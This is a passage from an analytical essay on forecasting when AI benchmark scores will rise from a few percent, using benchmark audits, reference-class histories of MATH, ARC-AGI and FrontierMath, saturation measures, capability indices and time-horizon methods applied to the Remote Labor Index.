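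The share of faulty tasks can be hard to guess from the outside. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems in its very difficult mathematics benchmark. Scores rose, and the ranking of the models stayed broadly the same. If every error had made a correct answer fail, the ceiling on scores before the audit would have been 58%, but some of the errors were probably harmless.

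Faults can also push scores up, since an incomplete test may accept a solution that does not work. *Every benchmark is broken* describes an audit of Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks that agents carry out in a computer's command line. The auditor had Claude Opus 4.5 rate how thoroughly the automatic tests checked each solution. Although the benchmark's makers had spent an average of three hours of human review on each task, 15 tasks rated low enough to suggest a real problem. If a benchmark has some faults that raise scores and others that lower them, its apparent ceiling can be near 100% even though no honest system would reach it.

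Audits often come late, after scores have already risen. OpenAI had recommended the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro as a successor to SWE-bench Verified. By the time OpenAI audited it in *Separating signal from noise*, the best models' score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Faulty tasks are easy to notice when they make up most of the remaining failures, but at a score of 2.5% they are hidden among hundreds of tasks that models fail for ordinary reasons.

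A forecaster who needs an early estimate can have experts check a random sample of the tasks. If three of 50 are faulty, the Wilson interval for the faulty share is 2% to 16%, which puts the ceiling between 84% and 98% if every fault causes correct work to fail. This estimate is imprecise, but much better than one fitted to low scores.

For many targets it is also precise enough. The table uses the logistic curve from 2.5% again, with the same starting growth and four different ceilings:

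| Ceiling | Months to reach 50% | Months to reach 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.1 | 29.1 |
| 90% | 21.7 | 32.4 |
| 80% | 22.6 | never |
| 60% | 26.9 | never |

Lowering the ceiling from 100% to 90% delays the forecast date of a 50% score by about 18 days, far less than switching from the logistic to the probit curve does. It delays the date of an 80% score by more than three months and makes a 95% score impossible. The choice of ceiling therefore matters most for high targets.

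If the benchmark's makers repair faulty tasks during the forecast period, the ceiling rises and unchanged models may score higher. The forecaster then needs old models' scores on the repaired version to avoid mistaking the repair for progress.

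## How earlier benchmarks rose from a few percent

Early scores on a new benchmark provide little evidence of how fast scores will rise, so forecasters look at older benchmarks. They use a reference class, or group of comparable past cases, which here consists of benchmarks whose best score started below about 10%. For each one, a forecaster wants to know when the best score passed 10%, 50% and 90%, and how long the odds of success took to double as scores rose.

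### Benchmarks that started near the floor

MATH, the oldest case, is a set of problems that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues collected from school mathematics competitions. The best language model tested in their 2021 paper, *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, solved 6.9% of them. Google's Minerva reached 50.3% in June 2022 by taking the most common answer from many attempts. By November 2024, top models scored above 90%, according to *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024).

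FrontierMath is a much harder successor to MATH. Epoch AI commissioned hundreds of unpublished problems for it from more than 60 mathematicians, and none of the six models in the first test solved more than 2%. In 2025 Epoch AI added Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems, and the original set became Tiers 1–3.

The other family is ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles that most people can solve without training. In the original 2019 version, described in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1*, the solver sees about three examples of one colored grid changing into another and must infer the rule. ARC Prize, a nonprofit, followed it with ARC-AGI-2 in 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 in 2026. The latest scores for all three come from the dated table in ARC Prize's *Results*.

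| Benchmark (tasks behind the scores) | First score | Passed 10% | Passed 50% | Passed 90% | Latest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (5,000) | 6.9%, March 2021 | by June 2022 | by June 2022 | by November 2024 | above 90% |
| ARC-AGI-1, language models only (100) | 0%, 2020 | by December 2024 | by December 2024 | by June 2026 | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (120) | single digits, March 2025 | by late 2025 | by June 2026 | by July 2026 | 95.8% |
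| ARC-AGI-3 (interactive games) | 0.51%, March 2026 | July 2026 | September 2026 | September 2026 | 100% |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 (290) | under 2%, November 2024 | by January 2025 | after November 2025 | after November 2025 | 38% in November 2025 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (48, later 41) | 2%, July 2025 | by November 2025 | by September 2026 | by September 2026 | 98% |

Three other benchmarks have less complete records. SWE-bench asks models to fix 2,294 real software problems. The best model in the original paper (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) solved 1.96%, and five months later the company Cognition reported 13.86% for its agent Devin on a random quarter of the tasks. Most developers then switched to SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of 500 tasks, so later scores aren't directly comparable with earlier ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, the best score without tools rose from about 9%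 in January 2025 to 37.5% that November. The hard tier of the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro started at 0% in June 2025, so its first score can't be used to calculate a doubling time.

### ARC-AGI-1: four years near zero, then a jump

GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize announced that a preview of OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7% on 100 unpublished tasks, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute.

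In May 2024, when GPT-4o came out, a forecaster could hardly have predicted the rise that followed from the scores available. If GPT-3 scored 0% on 100 tasks, its true success rate could have been as high as 3%, so the doubling time of the odds of success since 2020 could have been as long as five years. Going from 5% to 50% takes 4.2 doublings of the odds. Even if the odds doubled every year, the forecast would have put 50% in August 2028.

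ARC Prize attributes the jump to a new kind of model. It says that GPT-3 and GPT-4 mostly retrieved and applied memorized patterns, which doesn't work on puzzles designed to be new. o3 seemed to generate many chains of reasoning for each puzzle and search among them for a good one, though ARC Prize says it can only speculate about the details. The one earlier sign of the jump was that o1, OpenAI's earlier reasoning model, had scored much higher than GPT-4o.

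Computing power alone is an unlikely explanation. The 172-fold increase in compute, or 7.4 doublings, raised o3's odds of solving a task from 3.1 to 7.0, or 1.2 doublings. At that rate, going from GPT-4o's odds to o3's would take about 200 billion times as much compute. This estimate is crude because another model may benefit more or less from extra compute, but it supports ARC Prize's view that GPT-4 could not have reached these scores with more compute. Training on similar puzzles may also have helped. OpenAI had trained o3 on 75% of the public training set, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training.

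The jump also looks smaller if the series includes programs other than language models. Simple programs that tried huge numbers of possible rules had reached up to 50% years earlier, and by December 2024 a large ensemble of low-compute competition entries scored 81% on another private set. The best score by any system therefore did not stay at 5%. Someone who had counted those programs would have left ARC-AGI-1 out of the reference class, or at least known that existing methods could solve many of its puzzles.

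### FrontierMath: 2% to 38% in a year

FrontierMath's early history looks quite different depending on whose tests a forecaster accepts. In December 2024, six weeks after the benchmark's launch, OpenAI announced a score of 25.2% for o3. The version OpenAI later released scored about 10% in independent tests, according to posts collected by Lightnews. A comment in *Don't over update on FrontierMath results* describes the same gap for the smaller o3-mini. OpenAI had published two scores for that model, one of at most 10% and one of at least 25%, and Epoch AI measured 11%.

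With OpenAI's figure, the odds doubled every ten days until Christmas, then slightly less than doubled over the next eleven months. With Epoch AI's figure, they doubled about once a month until o3-mini's release in January 2025, then about every four months. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists possible reasons for the difference: OpenAI may have used a stronger scaffold or more compute, and its score may come from a different selection of 180 problems. OpenAI also funded the benchmark and has access to many of the problems and solutions.

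In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 38% on Tiers 1–3 in Epoch AI's tests. Epoch AI had raised the token budget tenfold that month because models increasingly ran out of tokens before answering, so some of the increase since January probably comes from the larger budget. Ten of the 290 problems never ran properly because of technical failures and counted as wrong, so a complete run could have scored up to 41%.

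Unlike ARC-AGI-1, FrontierMath launched after reasoning models had arrived, and one of them, o1-preview, was among the six models that scored below 2% at the time. Scores then rose as developers released stronger reasoning models, and such progress is easier to extrapolate than the arrival of a new method. Even so, the odds doubled about four times as fast in the first three months as in the rest of the year.

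### Why Epoch AI replaced the first version

When FrontierMath launched, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated from a second review of a random sample that about one in 20 problems contained an error. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of all problems, and that most of the flags looked valid. After human review, the final figure was 42%, and Epoch AI released a second version of the benchmark in June.

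The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* breaks down that figure. Epoch AI corrected 123 problems and removed five in Tiers 1–3, and corrected 12 and removed seven in Tier 4. The total is 147 of 350 problems, eight times the original estimate. Some of the corrections may have been minor, but a second review by experts had clearly missed many errors.

The errors have little effect on early growth, as with any lowered ceiling. If half of the faulty problems rejected every correct answer, the ceiling would be 79%. Measured against the sound problems only, the score would have risen over the year from 2.5% to 48% instead of from 2% to 38%, and the doubling time of the odds would have been 2.4 months instead of 2.5. But the errors can severely limit high scores. If all 19 faulty Tier 4 problems had rejected correct answers, no model could have scored above 62% on the first version.

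On the second version of FrontierMath, GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Henry (2026) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* that later in September it solved the last problem in the set that no model had solved. In July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 had solved one of 48 Tier 4 problems, in a run where technical errors affected eight of the problems.

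### ARC-AGI-3: the same model at 63% and at 99.9%

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from near 0% to near 100% in less than six months. An agent plays unfamiliar games without knowing the rules or the goal, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people playing for the first time. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that 100% means completing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline. Because the score isn't a success rate, odds calculated from it are only a rough measure of growth.

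The best verified score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.51% in March 2026 and 7.78% on 9 July. On 2 September, GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9%, but that run used software that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score was 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard scaffold, where it keeps only the notes it writes down.

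Older models had also been capable of far more than their official scores showed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the same two changes, keeping the reasoning and condensing the history, tripled the score of GPT-5.6. Zeng and colleagues built a scaffold that has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens, and use it to plan. It raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.33% to 95.35%. The gain on hidden games might be smaller, because the team could adapt its software to the public ones. Still, the 7.78% score from early July was far below what models available at the time could achieve.

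The rise did not extend to most models. In ARC Prize's table, Inkling 2 Small, a November 2026 model from Thinking Machines, scores 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 scores 61.3% and 2.82%. A forecast of the best score on such a benchmark applies only to a few leading systems and would be wrong for almost all others.

Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose more slowly, and its yearly competition provides a separate series of scores for small systems that can run offline. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winning team scored 24.03% with a system that was trained on large amounts of synthetic data and then trained further on each puzzle while solving it. A year later, the winner scored 91.25% (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). The organizers' analysis (ARC Prize, 2025) attributes the progress of 2024 to reasoning models and that of 2025 to "refinement loops", in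 which a system repeatedly improves its own answer.

### How fast the odds doubled

On FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, the odds of success grew by a factor of 30 in 12.3 months, from 0.0204 to 0.613, so their doubling time over the whole year was 12.3 × ln 2 / ln 30, or 2.5 months. The table gives the results of the same calculation for each benchmark. It splits FrontierMath's year in two and uses Epoch AI's own measurements.

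| Benchmark | Period | Scores | Doubling time of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, standard scaffold | March to July 2026 | 0.51% to 7.78% | 0.9 months |
| | July to September 2026 | 7.78% to 62.7% | 0.4 months |
| | September to November 2026 | 62.7% to 81.2% | 1.6 months |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | November 2024 to January 2025 | under 2% to 11% | at most 1.1 months |
| | January to November 2025 | 11% to 38% | 4.1 months |
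| ARC-AGI-1, language models | May to December 2024 | 5% to 75.7% | 1.2 months |
| | December 2024 to June 2026 | 75.7% to 98.5% | at most 4.0 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July to November 2025 | 2% to 19% | 1.2 months |
| | November 2025 to September 2026 | 19% to 98% | 1.2 months |
| SWE-bench | October 2023 to March 2024 | 1.96% to 13.86% | 1.7 months |
| ARC-AGI-2, competition | late 2025 to late 2026 | 24.03% to 91.25% | 2.4 months |
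| Humanity's Last Exam | January to November 2025 | 9.1% to 37.5% | 3.8 months |
| MATH | March 2021 to June 2022 | 6.9% to 50.3% | 4.2 months |
| | June 2022 to November 2024 | 50.3% to above 90% | at most 9.0 months |

(The ARC-AGI-3 rows assume that ARC Prize's standard scaffold stayed much the same from March on. The 81.2% is Claude Fable 5.2's score, as given by Faisal.)

Seven of these benchmarks started their first period below 10%, and during that period the odds of success doubled every 0.9 to 4.2 months. A benchmark at 2.5% needs 5.3 doublings of the odds to reach 50%, which would take five months at the fastest of these rates and 22 months at the slowest. Without adjustments, the odds on the Remote Labor Index doubled every 2.6 months, which is slower than on five of the seven benchmarks.

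That ranking overstates how quickly scores rose on the older benchmarks, because several of their first periods are short and end with a jump. Over FrontierMath's full first year, its doubling time was 2.5 months, almost the same as the index's. Small counts add uncertainty too. If the best model on Tier 4 had solved three problems in July 2025 instead of one, the doubling time to November would be 2.4 months, twice as long.

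The table is also some evidence against a constant doubling time for the odds, which a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% requires. On FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, growth in the odds slowed by a factor of almost four between the two periods. On ARC-AGI-3, it sped up and then slowed. Growth kept the same pace only on Tier 4, where the last period compares the faulty version with the corrected one. A forecaster who takes a growth rate from a benchmark's first few months should expect the later rate to differ by a factor of two or more, and slowing seems more common than speeding up.

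### How often benchmarks saturate

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) is the largest systematic study of what happens to benchmarks as they age. It covers 60 text-based benchmarks and tests which of 14 properties, such as a benchmark's age, its number of tasks and whether its test questions are public, are associated with saturation.

They measure saturation by how close together the top five models are. Let s₁ be the best score, s₅ the fifth best, and SE the standard error of the difference between them:

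R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE

saturation index = e^(−R²)

If the five models have the same score, R is zero and the index is 1. If their scores are far apart, the index is close to 0. To keep large benchmarks from dominating the results, the standard error uses the square root of the number of tasks, so a benchmark with 240 tasks counts as if it had about 15.

By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, with an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those were above 0.9. The highly saturated share was 43% among benchmarks up to two years old and 55% among those more than five years old, though that trend was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with private test questions were no less saturated than public ones, but only eight of the 60 were private. Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age.

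Larger tests were also less saturated, and Akhtar and colleagues count size and age as the two most consistent predictors of saturation. Part of that result follows from the formula, because more tasks mean a smaller standard error and a larger R, which lowers the index even if the scores stay the same.

For forecasting from low scores, the index has a more serious problem, because it uses the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling. In October 2025, the top five agents on the Remote Labor Index had success rates between 2.5% and 1.25%:

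SE = √((0.025 × 0.975 + 0.0125 × 0.9875)/15.5) = 0.049

R = (0.025 − 0.0125)/0.049 = 0.26

saturation index = e^(−0.066) = 0.94

That counts as "very high" saturation, even though agents failed almost every task on the benchmark. The five best scores from 2026, which range from 41.3% down to 8.3%, give an index of about 0.005. Akhtar and colleagues use the term stagnation for cases where the top models are indistinguishable but well below the ceiling, and say that it is hard to tell from saturation in practice. We therefore can't assume that models have mastered all 29 benchmarks.

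A benchmark's status can also change quickly. The paper, dated February 2026, cites ARC-AGI as a benchmark that remained unsaturated despite long exposure. By that autumn, at least five models had scored exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 in ARC Prize's table, which gives an index of 1.

### The benchmarks that are missing

All the benchmarks in this reference class are famous, many of them because their scores rose. AI developers like to report tests on which a new model beats the last one. If every model stays at 3% on a benchmark, developers have little to announce, and testers eventually stop paying to run it.

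Akhtar and colleagues' selection shows how strong this filter can be. They found 190 benchmarks in 61 model reports from major developers. To stay in the study, a benchmark from those reports had to appear in at least five of them and have an up-to-date leaderboard with several models. The final 60 include some from other sources, so fewer than a third of the 190 remained. Many of the rest were probably unpopular or very similar to others, but any that had stalled would be among them. The researchers warn that widely adopted benchmarks may be overrepresented.

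The bias could also run in the opposite direction, since some hard benchmarks may never become well known because models master them so quickly. That seems less common among tests that start at a few percent, because a quick rise from such low scores gets attention.

Clear cases of stalling are hard to find, partly for this reason. ARC-AGI-1 would have counted as one for language models until 2024. Epoch AI has tried models on its own work, and none has met its standard for an employee. Those trials began only in autumn 2026, though, and a few months at zero could be a stall or just the first results in a longer series.

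A forecaster can at least calculate how much the missing cases might matter. Of the seven benchmarks with usable dates, five went from their first score to 50%: ARC-AGI-3 in 5 months, FrontierMath Tier 4 in at most 14, ARC-AGI-2 in at most 15, MATH in 16, and ARC-AGI-1 in 55, counting from GPT-3's zero. The other two, FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 and Humanity's Last Exam, were still below 50% in November 2025, after 12 and 10 months respectively.

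The Kaplan–Meier method, which comes from medical research, can use unfinished cases like the last two. Each time a benchmark reaches 50%, the method multiplies the probability of still being below 50% by the share of benchmarks under observation that have not just reached it. Counting the upper limits for Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-2 as exact, the probability of still being below 50% after 16 months is:

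6/7 × 3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 0.21

So a new benchmark would have a 79% chance of reaching 50% within 16 months, with a median time of just under 15. Now suppose there are also five forgotten benchmarks that started equally low and were still below 50% when testers gave up on them after two years. The calculation becomes:

11/12 × 8/9 × 7/8 × 6/7 = 0.61

The chance of reaching 50% within 16 months falls to 39%, and the median time to reach it rises to more than two years. Nobody knows whether there are zero, five or fifty such benchmarks.

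The known cases are not independent either. Two organizations made five of the seven benchmarks, and most of the rises came between late 2024 and late 2026, when the same few developers were improving the same kind of model. A single model, GPT-6 Astra, raised the top scores on both ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath Tier 4 past 90% in September 2026. The seven histories are therefore good evidence of how fast scores could rise in those two years, but much weaker evidence of how fast they will rise if AI progress slows down or speeds up.

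## Using general measures of capability to set the growth rate

In October 2025 the Remote Labor Index had a single round of scores, so it had no trend of its own. A forecaster who needed a growth rate could borrow one from measures with a longer history, in three steps:

1. Combine each model's results on many benchmarks into one number for its general ability.
2. Plot the best ability to date against time and extend the line.
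3. Convert future ability into a success rate on the new benchmark with a logistic curve.

The first two steps can use years of results from many benchmarks, but the third depends on the few successes on the new benchmark and is the weakest part of the method.

### One number for ability

The first step usually relies on item response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test-takers together. The probability that a model completes a task is:

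p = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. The log odds of success are a(θ − b). A model whose ability is one unit below a task's difficulty succeeds 27% of the time if a = 1, but 5% if a = 3. Fitting software searches for the values of θ, a and b that best explain the observed passes and failures. Adding the same number to every ability and difficulty leaves the predicted success rates unchanged, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

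The ability estimates rank AI models almost the same way when many results are missing. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) fitted this model to software, machine-learning, cybersecurity and office tasks, with results for only 51% of the model–task pairs. When the paper deleted 70% of those results and fitted the model again, the new ranking of the AI models had a correlation of 0.98 with the old one.

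The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the same idea to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra reported on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that the index combined 37 benchmarks, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led with 154 points, and the top score had recently been rising by 15.5 points a year.

The choice of benchmarks affects which model leads. In Liu and colleagues' estimates, Claude Opus 4.5 was ahead of Gemini 3 Pro. On the Remote Labor Index, Gemini 3 Pro completed three projects, half as many as Manus. These counts are too small to be strong evidence, but a forecaster shouldn't assume that the model with the highest general ability will set the record on a particular benchmark.

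Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises the more basic objection that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size, so a steady rise on an index need not mean steady improvement. Predicting a benchmark score requires only that each point on the index add about the same amount to the log odds of success on that benchmark. Forecasters can check this only after models have achieved a range of scores on the benchmark.

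### From ability to a score

FrontierMath shows how the conversion works. Gemini 3 Pro, with an index of 154, scored 38% on Tiers 1–3. Cotra expected the index to reach 169 by the end of 2026 and worked out that this corresponded to about 85%. The log odds of those two scores are −0.49 and 1.73, so each index point adds:

(1.73 + 0.49)/15 = 0.148

At 15.5 points a year, the log odds rise by 2.3 a year, and the odds of success double every 3.6 months. (Cotra expected the real score to be a little lower, perhaps 80%, because progress tends to slow near the ceiling.)

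The Remote Labor Index may not have the same slope, so the table gives forecasts for that slope, half that slope and double it, each at two rates of growth in ability. The forecasts start from the index's score of 2.5% in October 2025 and are for 9 November 2026.

| Log odds gained per index point | Index rises 15.5 points a year | Index rises 31 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.074 | 8% | 22% |
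| 0.148 | 22% | 75% |
| 0.297 | 75% | 99.7% |

The actual score was 41.3%. A twofold error in either the slope or the growth of ability is enough to change a forecast from 22% to 75%.

Estimates of how fast ability grows could realistically be wrong by that much. In April 2026, Epoch AI reported that progress had sped up on three of four capability measures, and that reasoning models were improving two to three times as fast as other models had. Those three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and use the results in training. The fourth, based on coding problems with no outside tools and only five attempts, showed no acceleration.

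METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later studied progress at Anthropic. It concluded that capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Outsiders can't fully check this conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

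If the capability index rose at twice its old rate, the growth on the Remote Labor Index implies a slope of about 0.10 per point, which is lower than FrontierMath's. If the capability index rose at its old rate, the implied slope is 0.21. Better scaffolds also raised scores on the Remote Labor Index, so the slope for the models alone is probably lower in both cases.

### A two-step forecast and its result

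Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tested whether estimating a model's general ability first helps to forecast its benchmark score. They compared forecasts made directly from a model's release date or training compute with forecasts that used the date or compute to predict a measure of ability, then used that measure to predict the score. One measure was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. The other, PC-1, was a weighted combination of benchmark scores, with weights chosen to capture as much of the difference between models as possible.

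The backtest sorted 38 models by release date into four groups. It fitted each method to the first group to predict the second, then to the first two to predict the third, and so on. Across six benchmarks, it counted errors only for models that set a new record.

| Forecast goes through | Error starting from release date | Error starting from training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (direct) | 12.5 points | 11.9 points |
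| Elo rating | 9.5 points | 19.7 points |
| PC-1 | 8.2 points | 10.5 points |

The errors are root-mean-square errors, which give extra weight to large misses. The extra step reduced the error by a quarter to a third when the forecast started from the release date, but when it started from compute, forecasting through Elo was much worse than forecasting directly. Even the best error, 8.2 points, is more than three times the first score on the Remote Labor Index. Some of the test periods were also only two months long.

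Pimpale and colleagues then used release dates and Elo ratings to forecast scores on agent benchmarks, because both are public for nearly all leading models. They forecast that in January 2026 models would score 54% on SWE-bench Verified in the paper's own simple scaffold and 87% in the best scaffolds available. Claude 3.5 Sonnet already solved about 33% of the problems in the simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one, which more than tripled its odds of success.

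Epoch AI's review of forecasts for 2025 reported a best score of 81% at the end of that year. The 87% forecast was six points too high, or about three to four months too early at the assumed growth rate. Pimpale and colleagues had expected their forecast to be too low, because their method ignored the new reasoning models.

This is a good result, but the best score was already above 60% when they made the forecast. Their forecast for RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, is closer to forecasting on a new benchmark, because they had scores for only eight models. They expected models to match the human experts around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033.

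### Limits that move over time

A forecast of this kind also assumes that the link between ability and score stays the same for later models. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tested a similar assumption with about 7,000 models. Instead of an ability index, they used the compute spent on pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. For each amount of compute, they estimated a capability limit, the score that 98% of finished models do not exceed. They fitted a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve:

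limit = y₀ + L × σ(a + b × log₁₀ C)

C is compute, y₀ is the lowest score on the curve, and y₀ + L is the curve's ceiling. The curve was fitted to models from one period and checked against models from the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models on or below the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On hard mathematics problems, too many new models scored above the curve, because developers had found ways to get higher scores from the same pre-training.

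The four stable benchmarks mainly test knowledge and general reasoning. The Remote Labor Index is probably more like the mathematics problems, because agents can improve at freelance work through later training and better scaffolds. If so, a link fitted to today's agents would give forecasts that are too low. The tests also covered only amounts of compute that the earlier models had already reached, so they provide little evidence about extending the curve to much larger models.

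### Why a few solved tasks leave the slope uncertain

Item response theory provides the most information about a task when some models complete it and others fail. If every model fails, the task is probably hard for them, but the results can't show whether models will complete it next year or in a decade. For this reason, Liu and colleagues left out the cybersecurity tasks that no model had solved.

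On the Remote Labor Index, that rule would have removed almost all of the projects. The six agents in the first main comparison had 25 successes in total. Those successes covered at most 25 different projects, so at least 215 of the 240 were unsolved.

A forecaster can instead ignore the individual projects and estimate the slope from the agents' totals. Suppose the agents with two and six successes differed by ten index points (an invented figure). Their log odds are −4.78 and −3.66, so the slope is 1.12/10, or 0.11 per point. The standard error of the difference in log odds is:

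√(1/2 + 1/238 + 1/6 + 1/234) = 0.82

The 95% interval for the slope therefore runs from −0.05 to 0.27. If the best ability rises by 15 points, the forecast score rises from 2.5% to 12%, but the interval for the slope allows anything from no progress to 61%. This calculation treats both the starting score and the growth in ability as certain.

More models would narrow the range, especially if they are far apart on the index. Without them, the forecaster has to take the slope from other benchmarks, where it varies a lot. When Epoch AI built its mathematics index, it set the method so that 95% of the questions' slopes would fall within a factor of ten of the median.

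### Time horizons

Another way to put ability on a common scale is to use the time people need for the same work. METR's Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. To estimate it, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks and fits a logistic curve:

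p = σ(β × log₁₀(h/t))

Here t is the time a human needs for a task, h is the model's horizon, and β is the steepness of the curve. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and p is 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon therefore has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a human two hours. The model itself may take more or less time than that, and it can fail shorter tasks.

In METR's original trend, time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019. By November 2026, the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports that public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder software tasks.

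The growth rate seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and every version changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Liu and colleagues got a doubling time of about six months for an earlier period without timing anyone on most of their tasks. They estimated difficulty from the models' passes and failures, then converted it to human time with a line fitted to METR's tasks.

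Multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor does not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) allows difficulty to rise faster at some task lengths than at others. It finds that difficulty hardly increased between 2 and 30 minutes, so the tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for models than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the early growth in time horizons may therefore have occurred because longer tasks in this range were hardly more difficult.

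The horizons also transfer poorly to less tidy work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons converted from the Epoch index with those that OpenAI and Google reported from work inside their own companies. At 80% success, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

### The conversion fails on the Remote Labor Index

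The Remote Labor Index records how long each project took the professional, so it seems well suited to forecasting from time horizons. A forecaster could put each project's time into the formula and average the results.

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours (95% interval 5.3 to 66). The median project on the index took 11.5 hours, so if that horizon applied to the index, Opus 4.6 should have completed about half the projects. It completed 10 of 240, or 4.2%. Even a horizon of 5.3 hours would have implied a score of around 40%.

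The main problem is that agents don't fail more often on longer freelance projects, rather than that these projects are harder for their length than software tasks. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by human working time, success rates were flat or rose slightly as the projects got longer. Agents still can't do some work that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music or testing a real-time game, but they finish other work in minutes that would take a person hours, including some digital art and coding. The Center concluded that the time-horizon model fits the index poorly, and kept the success rate as its main measure.

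If the curve is flat, β is zero and the model has no 50% horizon. Growth in horizons then can't be converted into growth in the score either. Each doubling of the horizon adds β × log₁₀ 2, or 0.301β, to the log odds, so the same doubling can mean a lot of progress or almost none, depending on β.

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) gave more than 6,000 text-based workplace tasks to 41 language models and collected over 60,000 ratings from people with experience of the work. When a task took people ten times as long, the log odds of an acceptable answer fell by 0.27, a drop of about 6.6 percentage points in the share of acceptable answers. In METR's 2025 data, the same increase lowered the log odds of success by 1.08, four times as much.

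| | Fall in log odds when tasks are ten times longer | Doubling time of the horizon | Doubling time of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's software tasks | 1.08 | 3.6 months | 7.7 months |
| MIT's workplace tasks | 0.27 | 2.7 months | 23 months |
| Remote Labor Index | none | undefined | 2.6 months, from the scores |

In the first two rows, the last column is ln 2 / (0.301β) times the doubling time of the horizon. The first row is approximate because its slope comes from older data than its doubling time.

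The time horizon doubled faster on MIT's tasks than on METR's, but the odds of success grew only a third as fast. Mertens and colleagues note that when the curve of success rate against task length is nearly flat, a tiny improvement moves the 50% point a long way, so they prefer to measure progress by the success rate. For tasks that take 1.5 hours, the best models' success rate rose from about 60% in spring 2024 to above 70% in summer 2025.

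Forecasts for the Remote Labor Index based on METR's time horizons started far too high and grew too slowly. Even after the largest adjustments for dates and scaffolds, the odds of success on the index doubled every 5 months.

### Gradual gains at work

Mertens and colleagues describe their results as a rising tide, in which models get better at short and long tasks at the same time instead of suddenly mastering all tasks up to a certain length. If the trend continues, the success rate will be between 88% and 97% on most of their tasks by 2030. In *How will AI automation hit*, Murray quotes Mertens as saying that gradual change leaves "a window to adapt".

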